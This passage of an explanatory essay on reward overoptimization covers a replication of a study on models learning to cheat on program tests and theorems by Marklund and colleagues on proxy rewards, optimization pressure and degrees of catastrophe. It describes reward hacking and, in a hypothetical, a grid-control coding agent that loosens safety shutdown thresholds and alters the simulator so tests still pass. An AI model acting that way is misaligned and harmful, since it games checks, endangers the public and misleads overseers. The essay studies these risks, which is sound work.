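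Other results conflicted with Anthropic's. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning. When the institute combined the documents with prompts describing the cheats, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but its average fell significantly. Anthropic had found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable limited how far the effects of cheating spread to other behavior. But in the replication, the prompts that permitted cheating produced the most misbehavior on two evaluations, though the rates were low and the error bars were wide.

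Learning to exploit a score can therefore change a model's behavior elsewhere, but how much varies with the model and the training. The institute suggests that with only three cheats to learn, a model may memorize them instead of learning a general tendency to cheat. Both experiments used program tests, so they don't show whether exploiting a learned reward model would have the same effect.

### Pressure and capability

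The curves show the effect of optimizing a given policy harder, but the worry is about more capable systems. A more capable model might even overoptimize less, because it better understands what people want. In the 2022 experiments, larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones.

But leogao calls that finding "very preliminary". Capability can also matter at constant pressure, because a more capable agent can bring about outcomes that a weaker one can't, as in the abrupt transitions that Pan and colleagues found. Neither experiment provides much evidence of how well a large language model would keep its values as it gained abilities.

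*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes the limiting case in theory, where an agent knows its environment completely and chooses the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reaches them. The designer has to specify it before the agent learns about the environment.

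### Why competence is the danger

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent chooses its policy without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Such an agent is useless but nearly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and stays down. The best policy an agent can choose without this information earns an average true reward of V₀.

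Alternatively, an agent may know the environment perfectly but maximize a reward function unrelated to people's preferences. It will rearrange the world to suit that function, and people value hardly any of the possible arrangements. The best such reward function gives an average true reward V̄, which the paper takes to be close to zero and far below V₀. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

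One example is a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. A highly competent agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the proxy reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

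The theorem gives the least information about true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The KL term compares two coins whose chances of heads are V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward under the best unrelated reward function. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

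A simple case shows where 1/p comes from. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into L groups and the environment makes only one group attainable, so p = 1/L. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in nearly every group. If the groups have nothing in common, the designer must supply separate information for each, which multiplies the total information needed by L.

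The size of this requirement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With the invented values V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the KL term is 2.3 bits and the requirement is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. The labels on 300,000 comparisons supply at most 300,000 bits. But reward models usually start from language models trained on vast amounts of text, which also contains information about what people want, so 290 megabytes isn't obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues have a far larger requirement in mind. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

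The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes, and replaces p with the attainability of a whole cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose instead that a cluster contains 10 billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a billion. The agent could then reach at least one of them 99.995% of the time, and the factor of a billion would disappear.

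The theorem also assumes that random behavior is safe, since it requires V₀ to exceed V̄. This assumption seems reasonable for robots and power grids, where causing large-scale damage takes skill.

Above all, the theorem assumes an agent that pursues a fixed objective, so it can't show that trained systems pursue one. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with frozen parameters, which don't explicitly optimize any objective. They leave open when such systems are safe. The theory therefore assumes the fourth premise, as the argument from the curves does.

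### Limiting the pressure

Another objection is that developers don't have to optimize to the limit, and even a roughly chosen stopping point can keep most of the gain.

Marklund and colleagues support this objection with a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. (A larger λ here means more pressure, the reverse of its role as a penalty weight.) However few bits about true reward a designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit and some λ give better results than V₀. This requires only that some of those uninformed policies may turn out better than others. At low pressure, the agent uses the proxy mostly to choose among harmless policies, so even a little information helps.

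The law shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not how to find them or whether any particular flawed reward model will help. Rewarding outcomes is appealing because an agent might find solutions nobody knows how to specify, but limiting optimization pressure by keeping the agent close to familiar behavior rules many of them out. leogao adds that regularization, which favors simple solutions, fails when the simplest way to generalize from the training data is a bad one.

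The reply that matters most for the fourth premise is that stopping training early limits how hard training pushes the policy toward the reward model's score, but not how hard the finished system pursues any standard it may have learned. A developer could limit that too, for example by allowing less computation per answer or fewer actions, but the reward-model experiments don't show where to set such a limit.

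### A scale for catastrophe

"Catastrophe" in the theorem means only that true reward fell below a chosen threshold. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add a scale of severity. Its upper reference point is the baseline value, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

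V ≤ baseline − η · (baseline − orthogonal).

A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people below the baseline by a tiny η. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary arrangement. In Minecraft, that would mean replacing a carefully built city with random blocks or empty air. A malicious agent could do worse by building a city designed to horrify its owner, so the scale distinguishes indifference from malice.

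In a small grid world where a person gradually moves toward a preferred square, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent would therefore have to lower the value to about 3.9 to be 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the favorable starting position and 3.7 from the person's expected progress.

The paper offers a definition but doesn't prove anything new about how likely a misaligned agent is to cause such losses. By that definition, the reward-model experiments are far from catastrophe. A summarizer that ends up worse than its starting policy has failed at its task, but people can discard its summaries and remain close to the baseline.
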